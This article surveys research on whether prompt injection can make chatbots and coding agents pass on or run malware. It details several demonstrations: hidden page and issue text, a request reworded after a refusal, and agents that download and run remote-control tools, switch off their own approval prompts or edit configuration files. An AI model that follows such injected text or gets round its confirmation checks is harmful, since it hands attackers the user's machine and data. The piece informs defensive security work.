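# Can prompt injection make language models deliver malware?

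## What are prompt injection and malware, and what counts as delivery?

Prompt injection, a term coined in 2022, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The text is usually ordinary sentences. Malware is software meant to harm or exploit the system it runs on. Companies now connect language models to search engines, mailboxes and command lines, so a prompt injection that changes what a model writes may also change which link a person clicks or which program a computer runs.

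### One text for instructions and data

A language model is a program that continues text. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that the model uses probability distributions to estimate which character, word or string of words might follow a given passage (the prompt). If the text so far is a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, where a token is a word or a piece of one, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). This expression has no term for who wrote each token. The software around the model picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

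An application has to fit everything the model needs into this one sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer tells the model to be helpful and concise in a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the application places before everything else. When a user asks about the earnings of a company named ACME, the application searches a database, retrieves documents such as ACME's earnings announcement, and pastes them in alongside the question. The model receives a single run of text written by the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the documents.

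One of those documents may contain a sentence addressed to the model rather than to human readers. The model receives it in the same way as the developer's own sentences. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says more bluntly that there is neither data nor instruction inside the model, only the next token. He therefore doubts that the fix for SQL injection, an older attack on databases, will work for prompt injection.

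Applications put markers around the system prompt, the user's message and any outside content. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message and to give no authority to instructions in outside content, such as a web page. These measures help, but the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and the model learns the ranking through training, with no separate software to enforce it.

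*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels (system prompt, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, where the way a passage sounded affected the result more than its label did. The classifier gave passages of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the original labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

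Those detailed results come from one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that this kind of confusion correlates with obedience. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation doesn't prove that confusion about the speaker is the whole cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that applications can rely on labels as a boundary.

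### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Who is harmed by a prompt injection depends largely on who writes the injected text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer types something into a shop's chatbot that makes it drop the shop's rules, and the shop is harmed. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker plants text in content that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, without accessing the application himself. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

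NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the model's own user. Indirect injection therefore matters more for malware than direct injection does. An attacker who wants to reach other people's computers gains little by misleading a chatbot in his own browser, but instructions planted in a web page can reach everyone whose assistant reads it.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which attacks the safety filters built into a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), a software developer who helped to popularise the term prompt injection, objected that many people say it when they mean jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, is whether an application has joined untrusted text to a prompt that the application's developer wrote.

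NIST draws the line differently, classing jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", a broad category that covers everything a hostile user might type. It reserves direct prompt injection for cases where the user's text comes after instructions with higher authority, such as a system prompt. A single message can therefore be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. NIST also notes that an indirect injection may use jailbreak techniques to get past a model's training. The categories therefore partly overlap, and no definition will separate them completely.

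Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a virus has obtained the virus but has not delivered it to anyone. They can then spread it by email or USB stick, as virus writers did before language models existed.

### From text to running code

A language model on its own only produces text, and something must turn that text into action before it can harm a computer. Increasingly, that something is an agent, which is a language model connected to tools for actions such as running commands, browsing or sending mail. NIST describes the mechanism as a loop. The software prompts the model, the model's output names a tool and the values to give it, and the software runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the task is finished. Each pass through the loop can affect the outside world, and it can also bring in injected text, because the tool's result may be a web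 page or a file that a stranger wrote.

Coding agents read and write software and can usually run commands on a developer's machine. Many of them also look for an instruction file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads and follows by design when it works on a project. Here perfect labels would not help much. The agent is supposed to obey the file, so anyone able to edit it can give orders without having to confuse the model about who is speaking. (The same goes, more mildly, for a user who asks an assistant to carry out the installation steps on some web page. She has asked it to take instructions from a stranger.)

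The term "malware" is older than "prompt injection". NIST's glossary collects more than a dozen official definitions of malware and malicious code. Some require that the program enter a system covertly, some that it infect a host, and the broadest cover any software or firmware meant to perform an unauthorised process that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware all qualify. A paragraph of injected English fits awkwardly under definitions that refer to programs and code, although Greshake and colleagues argued that prompts can themselves act as malware. The plain sense of the word, harmful software, is safer for deciding what counts.

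Security researchers distinguish an attack's payload, the part that does the harm, from the means of delivering it. For example, an email might carry a program that is disguised as an invoice and encrypts the recipient's disk. The encrypting code is the payload, and the email and the disguise are the means of delivery. In a supply-chain attack, the means of delivery is software or an update that the victims already trust. In prompt injection, it is the injected text together with the model that acts on it.

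Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. It is often the step just before malware, but it can also happen without any. For example, an agent that deletes a folder on an attacker's orders has given the attacker remote code execution. Command and control is a channel through which an attacker sends new orders to a system after compromising it. Malware that opens such a channel lets an attacker who has tricked the system once keep access to it.

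These distinctions exclude much of what injections can do. An assistant that forwards private mail to an attacker has caused a serious breach, and one that gives a false summary of a contract perhaps has too, but neither has delivered malware.

### Relay, execution and spread

Delivery takes three forms, which differ in who or what receives the malicious material from the model.

In a relay, the model passes something malicious to a person. For example, a man wants to open an old drawing file and asks a chatbot with web search for a free viewer. One of the pages the chatbot retrieves contains injected text, and the chatbot recommends the attacker's download site. He installs the "viewer" and infects his computer with malware. NIST says attackers could use indirect injection this way, making a chatbot send its own users to websites with downloadable malware. The person still has to act, so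 his own caution or his browser's warnings could prevent the infection. But he probably trusts a recommendation he asked for more than a link in an unexpected email.

In execution, the model runs the malicious code itself, so a person doesn't have to do that last step. For example, a student downloads a small game from a public code repository and asks a coding agent to get it working. The setup notes contain an instruction aimed at the agent, and the agent responds by running a command that fetches and starts a second, malicious program. Depending on her settings, she may have to approve the command first. If a chatbot without tools had printed the same command and she had pasted it into a terminal, the case would be a relay.

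Spread means that the model passes the injection on to another AI system. In NIST's example, a model built into a mail program reads an email containing an injection, which makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. If the recipients also have assistants that read their mail, the process can repeat, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. Spread by itself doesn't put malware on any computer, but it increases the number of places where a relay or an execution could follow.

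One attack can combine all of these. The model usually carries or fetches a payload that somebody else wrote, and seldom writes one itself. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Claude Computer Use, a demo in which Anthropic's model operates a desktop computer. A web page contained text asking the agent to download a file and launch it, which Willison called pretty much the simplest attack that could work. The file already existed, so Claude only had to download and open it.

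Attackers have reason to prefer this approach. Developers train models to refuse requests to write malicious code, and any code a model did write would have to work on the first attempt on a machine the attacker has never seen. A request to download a tool looks routine. Even a firm refusal to write malware therefore offers limited protection, because the model doesn't need to write any malicious code. Destructive one-line commands are a borderline case, because they are short enough for either the injected text or the model to supply.

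### What counts as evidence

Evidence about prompt injection varies widely in strength and falls into three grades: demonstrations, planted attempts and confirmed incidents. A demonstration, such as Rehberger's, is an attack that researchers carry out on systems they own or have permission to test. It can show that an attack is possible under the conditions they chose, but not that anyone outside the test has suffered one. A planted attempt is an injection found in real use, with no evidence that a model obeyed it. It suggests that someone wanted a model to do something, though that may have been harmless. In a confirmed incident, a model obeyed the injection and the consequences reached someone who had not agreed to a test.

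Planted attempts are the easiest to overrate, because people call the text an "injection" whether or not it ever worked. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers for phrases typical of injections. They could confirm about half of the matches (15,387 of 31,206) as injections. The same phrases also appear in tutorials, documentation and news stories about prompt injection, where they aren't meant as instructions.

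A genuine injection may also never reach a model. Just over half of the confirmed injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, technical lines that a web server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. If an application gives its model only the page's text, injections in the headers don't reach the model.

Even if the text reaches a model, the model may not follow it. Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections from their collection and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, asking each time for a summary of the page. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, was about 1.6% (81 of 5,200 runs). It reached 3.9% when the models got plain text and fell to 0.2% when they got the server's full response, including headers. Some of that drop came from errors rather than resistance, because the full responses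 were so long that about a quarter of those runs ended in an error. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but complied anyway.

Summarising a page is also a much narrower job than an agent's, and the researchers say they did not test whole agents. An agent has its own system prompt, tool rules and perhaps filters, so its rate could be higher or lower than 1.6%.

Showing that a model followed an injected instruction requires records from the victim's side of what text the model received, what it wrote and which tools it called. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include all of these. Without such logs, a command that an agent ran for an attacker may look much like one the user typed.

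## Can injected text make a model give its user a malicious link, command or piece of code?

In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, to recommend links of their choosing to its user. Other researchers have since done the same with newer assistants, using files, commands and code as well as links. In all of these demonstrations, a person has to do something before any harm occurs, though sometimes they only have to open a file.

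### Bing Chat and the first mock-ups

Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, could open in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the page the user had open. The researchers wrote instructions into a page as an HTML comment, which browsers don't display but Bing Chat read with the rest of the page. They kept the page on their own machine so that no stranger could come across it.

One injected instruction told the model only to persuade the user to follow a link, and the model generated its own pretext, an urgent security update for Edge. Another told it to include the link in an otherwise normal answer, as a suggestion for further information. Greshake and colleagues considered this subtler version more dangerous because Bing Chat's answers routinely contained such links. Markdown, the notation chatbots use to format their text, also helps the attacker because it lets a model show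 harmless words in place of the real address.

The researchers tested the email attack on a mock-up assistant with no access to a real mailbox. The assistant could read messages, look through an address book and send mail, and the researchers supplied prepared content for each of these tools. When an incoming email contained instructions to pass it on, the assistant sent it to other people in the address book. This attack was a forerunner of later self-copying prompts.

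For all of these results, Greshake and colleagues published their prompts and example conversations but no success rates, so readers can't tell how often Bing Chat obeyed. They noticed that the model usually kept following an injection for the rest of the conversation. They also found that Bing Chat would stop a session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page. Because they tested a chatbot from early 2023, their results are weak evidence about the assistants people use in 2026.

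### Links and files from current assistants

The closest modern counterpart to the Bing Chat test is *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026. Permiso's researchers added a few lines of instructions to a project description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then used a Firefox menu entry that sends the current page to ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, but added a message that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click. The same lines had the same effect on an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted.

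Both the model and ChatGPT's website contributed to the problem. The website turned links from a stranger's page into clickable links in ChatGPT's answer, with no label showing their source, and it loaded images automatically. Permiso could therefore place a QR code in the answer. Someone who scans it opens the attacker's address on a phone, where the desktop browser's checks don't apply. Loading an image also gave the attacker's server the reader's IP address and the time of the answer, even if the reader didn't click or scan anything.

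To fall for the attack, a user had to visit the page, ask for a summary and then click or scan. Permiso's scenarios involved phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords or other private information. An attacker could put a malware download behind the same link, but Permiso didn't test whether anyone would install it.

OpenAI responded through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for other companies. Permiso sent its first report on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem. A fuller report on 1 May was labelled "Not Applicable" and later "duplicate", which suggests that someone else had already reported it. Permiso hadn't heard of a fix when it published on 29 May. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the technology news site The Register also reproduced the attack that day.

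The Hacker News (2026) describes two similar cases. In March, Permiso used instructions in an email to influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, hidden instructions in an article led to a summary that tricked users into approving an authorisation step. BrowserOS's developers have patched that flaw.

In January 2026, Radware, another security company, reported attacks on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT in which the assistant makes the malicious file itself. *The AI Is the Phisher* describes these attacks. The injected text was in a shared document or in an email that the assistant could read through a connected mailbox. In Radware's example, the user asks for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant follows the injected text, writes an HTML page that looks like an Amazon checkout, and gives the user a link to it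 as the answer. The user clicks the link, which downloads the file, then opens it and enters a password, an address and card details. The page sends these to the attacker.

In a variant of the attack, the user doesn't have to type anything. The assistant gathers data about the user from its memory or connected services and writes it into the file, which sends the data off as soon as the user opens it. In Radware's tests, the data included a home address and the time the user usually got home.

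A file that transmits private data when someone opens it would count as malware under the broader definitions, though a mild kind, since an HTML page normally stays confined to the browser. Unusually, the model wrote the payload. The document that started the attack contained no executable code, so a virus scanner looking for such code would have found none.

Microsoft told Radware that it had passed the report to the team responsible for the product. OpenAI, again through Bugcrowd, classed the report as not applicable, saying Radware hadn't shown how the attack differed from any other in which a victim is persuaded to open a malicious file. Radware answered that here the victim starts the conversation and is waiting for a reply, and heard nothing more. OpenAI has a point about the last steps, since attackers have long persuaded people to click on and open email attachments, but it overlooks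 the fact that its own product made the file and gave it to the user. When Radware tested again later, the attack no longer worked on either assistant, so Radware infers that these particular routes are closed.

### Installation advice and commands

An assistant can also do harm through advice alone. In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) tested this on assistants built into web browsers. He put the injected text in the web address, after a # sign. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, but the assistants he attacked passed the whole address to the model. An attacker can therefore use the address of any genuine site without breaking into it, and the site's logs will show nothing unusual. The victim has to open the doctored address and then ask the assistant a question.

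One of Simonovich's six scenarios involves malware. A user on a shop's page asks how to install a product, and the assistant answers with steps that include downloading the attacker's package. On a support page for a household device, the assistant tells the user to open a network port and add the attacker's login key, which gives the attacker access to the device without a download. Simonovich used demonstration pages and tested three products in mid-2025.

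| Assistant | Result in the malware scenario | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | Steps, with a direct link | Bugcrowd closed the report in August; Perplexity's case became critical in October, and its final fix followed on 18 November |
| Copilot for Edge (Microsoft) | Steps, with a confirmation dialog when the user clicked the link | Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October |
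| Gemini for Chrome (Google) | Steps, with links that often led to a Google search instead | Google marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and the issue remained open on 25 November |

The safeguards in Edge and Chrome took effect only after the injection had succeeded. They made the link less useful to the attacker but did not remove the bad advice, and advice to open a port doesn't need a link. Simonovich tried the same text on Claude for Chrome and on OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and it failed on both. He doesn't explain why. Perhaps those assistants never received the end of the address, or their models ignored it.

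In 2025 the security company CloudSEK used injected text to make an AI summarising tool include instructions to run a command in its summaries. Criminals already trick people into running commands without AI, in a scam known as ClickFix. A web page shows a fake error message or a "prove you're human" check, and the visitor follows its instructions to paste a command into the computer.

CloudSEK built a page with a few harmless paragraphs about nerve signalling. Below them, in invisible text, it put dozens of copies of instructions for running a Windows command, along with an order to output that text and ignore everything else. This repetition, which CloudSEK calls "prompt overdose", is meant to crowd the visible paragraphs out of the model's attention. Sider.ai, a commercial summarising tool, output instructions to open the Windows Run box, paste in a command and press Enter. CloudSEK had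 chosen a harmless command for the test. A summarising extension that CloudSEK wrote gave the same result.

Most of the summaries contained only the malicious steps. Occasionally the tool added a sentence about nerve signalling, which might have made an attentive reader suspicious. CloudSEK reports success in the majority of its tests but gives no count, and acknowledges that it covered only a limited number of tools. Its claim that any summariser is vulnerable if it takes in raw, unfiltered HTML goes well beyond the two results it shows, one of which came from its own software. Khodayari and colleagues measured a much lower rate, but for injections found on the web, whereas CloudSEK wrote its page specifically for this attack. CloudSEK doesn't record a response from Sider.ai.

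Here the user has to do more than click, because he must open a system tool he may never have used and run something he probably can't read. Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* reports that the security firm Guardio tried to remove the need for a user by aiming the same kind of lure at agents that can carry out the steps themselves.

### Backdoors in program code

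Programmers routinely accept code from language models, so an attacker who can influence that code doesn't have to persuade them to do anything unusual. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested this on an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. They put instructions in a comment inside a software package. If the programmer had the package open, the comment could influence Copilot's suggestions, but the effect was fragile and became much weaker in larger programs. The researchers pointed out that anyone who imports a package already lets its author run code. The injection's main advantage was that automated tests wouldn't detect it.

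By 2025 GitHub also offered Copilot as a coding agent. A project's maintainers can assign it an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Copilot then writes the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers can review and merge into the project. On a public project, anyone can file an issue.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this arrangement. The security firm set up a small web application in its own repository and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained text that GitHub's website doesn't display but Copilot receives. This text imitated an earlier conversation in which the user gave extra requirements and the assistant agreed to them. One requirement was to run a script from the internet, supposedly as a security measure, and never to mention it.

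Copilot worked behind a firewall that let it reach only approved sites. The firewall let the script through because those sites included the service GitHub uses to serve files from its repositories, where anyone can put a file.

The script changed the project's lock file, a long, machine-written list of the exact packages that a program needs. One entry pointed to a copy of a legitimate package with a backdoor added. Trail of Bits had asked for translations because they require a new package, so a reviewer would expect the lock file to change. Once the maintainer merges the pull request and puts the new version online, the attacker can send commands to the server inside ordinary web requests. Trail of Bits used the backdoor to read a system file that lists the machine's user accounts.

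This allowed remote code execution on any server that ran the application. Copilot had also run the attacker's script in its own workspace, but the lasting harm came from the code it gave the maintainer. The maintainer had to assign the issue, approve the pull request and deploy the result. Maintainers do these things every week, although the review gives them a real chance to catch the change. Trail of Bits expected them to miss it because programmers rarely read lock files line by line. That is plausible, but the firm didn't try it on reviewers who were unaware of the test. It left the issue and the pull request online so that readers could judge for themselves. Its account doesn't include a success rate or a response from GitHub.

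Khan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, also hid instructions in an issue, where the maintainer couldn't see them even by retrieving the issue's raw text from GitHub. He got Copilot to introduce a weakness into the project's build pipeline, the automatic steps that test and package its code. The attacker could then trigger that weakness from his own account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that coding assistants can pick up injections from material that users attach to a request, which can lead to a backdoor in the user's code.

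GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws in Copilot Chat, an extension for the code editor VS Code, that could have let malicious instructions in an issue or pull request leak access tokens or run code without asking the user. GitHub and the VS Code team addressed these flaws. Trail of Bits attacked a different product, so the fixes don't show that its method has stopped working.

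### Do people trust an assistant's link more than an email's?

Nearly everyone who has demonstrated these attacks argues that people will fall for them more readily than for a phishing email. Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users might trust a search engine's output over a phishing email, while Simonovich rates the likelihood of success as "far higher than with traditional phishing". Neither measured whether this is true, and nor did Permiso, CloudSEK or Radware.

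Radware's researchers make the most detailed case. They note that a phishing email arrives unasked, often at a bad moment, while someone who has just asked an assistant a question is waiting for the answer. The assistant can also tailor the lure to the user's task, as with the Amazon page. Companies have spent years training staff to look for unknown senders and misspelled addresses, but that training helps little when the message comes from the company's own Copilot.

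All of this is reasonable, but it needs testing. Researchers could show one group a link in an email and another group the same link in an assistant's answer, then compare how many people click. Until someone does this, the size of the advantage is a guess, and it might be small for people who have learned from experience that chatbots make things up.

Even if people trusted a link from their assistant much more than one in an email, injection wouldn't be the better method for an attacker. An email only has to get past the spam filter to reach someone's inbox. An injected link reaches people only if they have their assistant read the poisoned page and the model then obeys. If models obeyed 1.6% of the time, as in the test by Khodayari and colleagues, people would have to be about sixty times as willing to click the assistant's link for a poisoned page to catch as many of them as an email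 with the same number of readers. An attacker who writes for one product should do better than 1.6%, so the real disadvantage is probably smaller.

### The shared ChatGPT and Grok chats of December 2025

At least one person has infected a computer by following instructions on ChatGPT's website. The security company Huntress investigated the case on 5 December 2025 and describes it in *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*. A Mac user searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Google showed links to two chatbot conversations near the top of the results, one on ChatGPT's real website and one on the website of xAI's Grok. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, which looked like a normal troubleshooting guide, and pasted the command it recommended into the Mac's Terminal.

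The command installed a version of AMOS, a program that steals data from Macs. It prompted the user for their password, used it to take full control of the machine and set itself to run again whenever the computer restarted. AMOS collects saved browser passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets, and this version could replace two popular wallet apps with fakes. macOS gave no warning, because Gatekeeper, its check on newly downloaded software, doesn't inspect commands that users paste into the Terminal.

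The attackers had made the conversations themselves. According to Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025), they prompted ChatGPT until it produced an installation guide containing the malicious step, trimmed the conversation to the part that looked helpful, and created a public link with ChatGPT's sharing feature. They then paid for a sponsored search result or used other tricks to push the link up the rankings. In IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025), Jonathan Semon of Huntress says the attackers may instead have had the chatbot fetch text from elsewhere and display it, making it look like the chatbot's own advice.

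Huntress attributes the links' position to manipulated search rankings, while Semon told IT Brew that the customer had clicked on a sponsored result. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) supports Semon's account, reporting that a similar search returned the malicious ChatGPT conversation at the top of Google's sponsored results. Huntress also got the poisoned results with several other searches, including "free up storage on Mac", so the attackers were evidently targeting anyone short of disk space.

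As in the last step of CloudSEK's demonstration, the user ran a command recommended on a page with an AI company's name on it. But he never put a question to a model, so the attackers had no assistant to inject. The only model involved was the one they prompted in their own accounts, which was at most jailbreaking. The December infection is a real malware incident in which a chatbot's website delivered the malicious command, but not a confirmed case of prompt injection. A filter for injected text in the user's own assistant wouldn't have helped, because he read the attackers' chat directly.

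## Can injected text make an AI agent download and run malware?

Yes, injected text has done this in tests. Since October 2024, researchers have got agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and several smaller companies to run programs supplied by an attacker. In some of those tests, the program was a working remote-control tool of the kind criminals use. The Mac user who followed the shared ChatGPT conversation had to paste the command into the Terminal himself, but an agent with command-line access can run such a command itself, sometimes without asking first.

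### From a web page to a remote-controlled computer

Rehberger's 2024 test of Claude Computer Use is old, but it shows every step of such an attack. He describes it in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He set up a command-and-control server with Sliver, a program that security testers use to operate computers remotely. Criminals often misuse Sliver as malware, according to TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable*. Rehberger generated a Sliver program for Linux, put it on a web server, wrote a page with text addressed to the agent, and had Claude open the page.

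In his first attempts, Rehberger told Claude to download the program from the command line, but Claude balked at the untrusted address and the download tool. He then tried an approach that might work on a person, calling the program a support tool and asking Claude to download it in Firefox and open it. Claude clicked the link. It couldn't find the file in the download folder, so it searched the disk, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, giving him command-line access to Claude's machine.

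Claude searched the disk and changed the permissions to complete its task, although Rehberger hadn't told it to do either. A person tricked into downloading the same file might have given up at those obstacles.

In this attack, the model reads the attacker's text, treats it as part of its task, downloads a file, runs it and lets it contact the attacker. The model can stop the attack by refusing at any step where it chooses its next action. Claude refused to download the file, but Rehberger got past the refusal by rewording the request.

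If the software asks the user for approval before the agent acts, the user can stop the download or the launch. Approval prompts rarely keep the agent from reading the injected text, because few people want to approve every page an agent reads. They also work only if the user can tell that the "support tool" is unrelated to her request.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. If it allows connections only to approved sites, it may prevent the malware download and may also stop malware that is already running from contacting the attacker. It usually doesn't prevent downloaded malware from starting. Even without a network connection, malware can delete or alter whatever is in the sandbox, including the code the agent was working on.

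Claude Computer Use was in beta when Rehberger tested it, and Anthropic had warned users about prompt injection and advised them to keep Claude away from sensitive data. He gives no success rate. Anthropic has replaced the model several times since, so the test is weak evidence of how a current Claude model would respond to the same page.

### Devin

Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes Rehberger's attack on Devin, a coding agent from Cognition that works on its own machine, the DevBox. Willison dates the post to 6 August 2025 in *The Summer of Johann*. Rehberger asked Devin to look into a GitHub issue, which mentioned a tool that might help with debugging and linked to his website. Devin found further instructions there and downloaded a Sliver program. When its first attempt to run the program failed with a permission error, Devin changed the permissions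 and tried again, and the program connected to Rehberger's server.

Devin sometimes followed more complex instructions when he put them all in the issue, but linking to his own website worked more reliably. He had noticed while testing various agents that they readily click links.

Devin tended to cancel the program soon after starting it. Rehberger got around this by having his server send commands as soon as a new machine connected. An attacker could then steal secrets from the DevBox within milliseconds and could also install something that would survive the cancellation. An agent that notices a problem only after launching the program is probably too late to prevent harm.

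The malware in this test ran on Devin's machine, not the user's laptop. This limits the damage to what Devin can reach, but that may include private code and the keys to a company's other systems. Users can also give Devin tasks through the chat service Slack, in which case perhaps nobody is watching the session.

Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days, but more than 120 days later it still hadn't answered his questions about a fix. He recommended, among other things, blocking outgoing connections by default, running antivirus software on the DevBox, and asking for approval through a separate mechanism instead of the chat, which the model controls. He had a similar experience with OpenHands, another agent he turned into a remote-controlled machine. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* (2025) appeared more than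 140 days after his private report.

### Flaws that removed the approval step

GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code normally asked before it ran a command, but it could write files in the project's folder without asking. One of those files held editor settings, including an experimental one that switched off all confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a test in which Rehberger put injected text in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot turned that setting on and could then run commands without approval.

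Rehberger first had the agent open the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware, on Windows and macOS. He then had it download malware and connect the developer's machine to his server. This was worse than the Devin result because the machine was the developer's own. He also made a version in which the injected text was invisible to people. That version worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused it.

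Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, GitHub's owner, fixed it in its August update. Two other researchers had found it independently. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 13 August 2025, but that covers only what it knew at about the time of the fix.

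That same summer, Aim Labs, a security research group, found a similar weakness in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to services such as Slack. A configuration file lists the connections, and each entry can include a command that starts the program that makes the connection. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attacker who posts a message in a public Slack channel. Cursor fetches the message through its Slack connection, and the message leads the agent to "improve" the configuration file by adding an entry.

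Cursor immediately ran the command in any new entry, and it saved the agent's suggested edits to disk before the user accepted them. By the time the user could click "reject", the command had already run. Abu's command only created an empty file, so the demonstration, which Aim Labs named CurXecute, established remote code execution without running malware. An attacker could have used a command that downloaded malware instead.

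Aim Labs reported CurXecute on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers added a fix to their code the next day. According to The Hacker News (2025), the corrected version, 1.3, came out on 29 July. *CVE-2025-54135*, an entry from Hungary's cybersecurity institute (NKI), lists the corrected version as 1.3.9, so users are safer relying on that number.

Other coding agents had related flaws. Rehberger found that Amp could rewrite its own configuration in a way that led to remote code execution. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a flaw in Amazon's agent with the same impact as the one in Copilot, which Amazon patched without assigning a CVE number. Rehberger began the Amazon test by getting the agent to reveal its system prompt, a useful first step for an attacker. The security blog Insinuator (2026) also got the coding agent BlackboxAI to reveal its system prompt, which listed tools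 for running commands, editing files and operating a browser.

These patches restored the user's chance to refuse but did not make the models harder to mislead. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, treats the injection as a separate vulnerability that an attacker would chain with the missing approval. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin took a similar view after testing Copilot Chat. The Stack reports that he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably, so users would have to keep monitoring what it did.

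### Code in an email to Manus

Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their email. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the security firm Salt Labs sent a message with a hidden prompt to a Gmail account connected to Manus. Manus identified the prompt as malicious and told the user. Salt Labs examined how Manus had caught the prompt and concluded that the agent had begun to follow the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it.

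The researchers therefore looked for code that the mechanism wouldn't recognise in time. A common encoding failed, but an unusual way of disguising JavaScript worked. Manus ran the code, apparently while trying to decode it for display, and warned the user afterwards.

The code was a basic, harmless statement, and it ran in the server environment where Manus works, not on the user's computer. The email contained the code, so the agent did not download anything. Salt Labs showed that an email could make the agent run code, but did not demonstrate this with malware. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

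Attackers may not need to run their own program on such an agent. In an earlier test, described in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, Rehberger put injected text in a PDF. Manus read it and leaked the password for a development server on its machine, which he could use to log in and take control.

### Friendly Fire

Most of these demonstrations involve models from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published an attack on newer models in its *Exploit Brief*. The attack, called "Friendly Fire", worked on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5.

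The researchers added a malicious program to their copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographic locations. Nothing in the library's own code used this program. They also edited the README, the file that introduces the project, to include a short recommendation to run a security checker before submitting changes. Running the checker started the malicious program. The researchers then asked each agent, in one sentence, to perform security testing on the library.

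The agents read the README, found the checker and examined it. They concluded that it was safe and relevant to the task and ran it, which gave the researchers remote code execution on the machine. The attack relied on the agents' caution as well as their willingness to follow instructions, because the user's request for a security review gave them a good reason to run anything that looked like a security tool.

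The researchers ran Claude Code in "auto mode" and Codex in the equivalent "auto-review". In both modes, another AI component judges which commands are safe enough to run without asking the user. That component let the program through. Willison noted that by August 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans.

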